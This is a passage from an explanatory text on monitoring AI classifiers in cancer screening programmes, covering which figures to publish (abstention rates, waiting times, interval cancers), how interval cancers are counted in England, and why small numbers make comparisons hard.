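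Renshaw and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared laboratory staff. When the laboratory's sensitivity was 85%, people who called more slides abnormal also tended to miss fewer abnormal slides, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation was 0.28 when sensitivity was 88%, and there was none in a group chosen to average 95%. Good readers miss so few abnormal slides that their misses barely change the number they call abnormal. The groups had only 11 to 15 people, and a correlation is harder to detect among readers who are all similarly good, but a good classifier's misses would also have little effect on the number of slides it calls abnormal.

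### Figures to publish

No single figure covers both sudden faults and hidden misses, so a programme should publish several.

| Figure | Reason |
|---|---|
| Abstention rate, by cause | Gives early warning of a new camera, population or fault. |
| Disease found among abstained cases, as a number and as a share of all disease found | Shows how much the programme relies on its readers. A rising share may mean that diseased people's scores are falling. |
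| Median and longest waiting times, separately for answered and abstained cases | An overall average hides the people at the back of the queue. |
| Abstained cases that nobody has read | Any disease among them goes undetected, however good the readers are. |
| Interval cancers, by who gave the negative result | Includes confident misses, which none of the other figures count. |

Waiting times need to be separated by group because they can differ so much between the two. In the London trial, the software typically finished 18 minutes after the mammogram, while the first human reading took just over two days.

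Programmes should break all these figures down by site and by patient group. A national average can hide a problem at one clinic with a new machine. A group in which the classifier is often confidently wrong may have few abstentions and quick results, and so appear well served until its interval cancers are diagnosed.

When English services count interval cancers, they include invasive cancers diagnosed within 36 months of screening, but they review all cancers diagnosed up to 40 months after it because some invitations go out late. *NHS breast screening programme screening standards* warns that late invitations invalidate many measures based on a 36-month interval. A programme that slows its invitations to clear a backlog therefore makes its interval cancer figures harder to compare with those from earlier years.

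The other difficulty is small numbers. A site that screens 5,000 women a year can expect about 15 interval cancers from each year's screening, but chance alone could make the count as low as about 8 or as high as 22. Even the Swedish MASAI trial, with over 100,000 women, couldn't establish whether its software raised or lowered the interval cancer rate. The Google researchers estimate that comparing the software with human readers in one patient group requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. They estimate that this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the rate in their own data, 8 cancers per 1,000 women, it would take about 19,000 to 25,000. Programmes will need to pool figures over several years for small sites and minority groups, and should start a new count if the software or camera changes.
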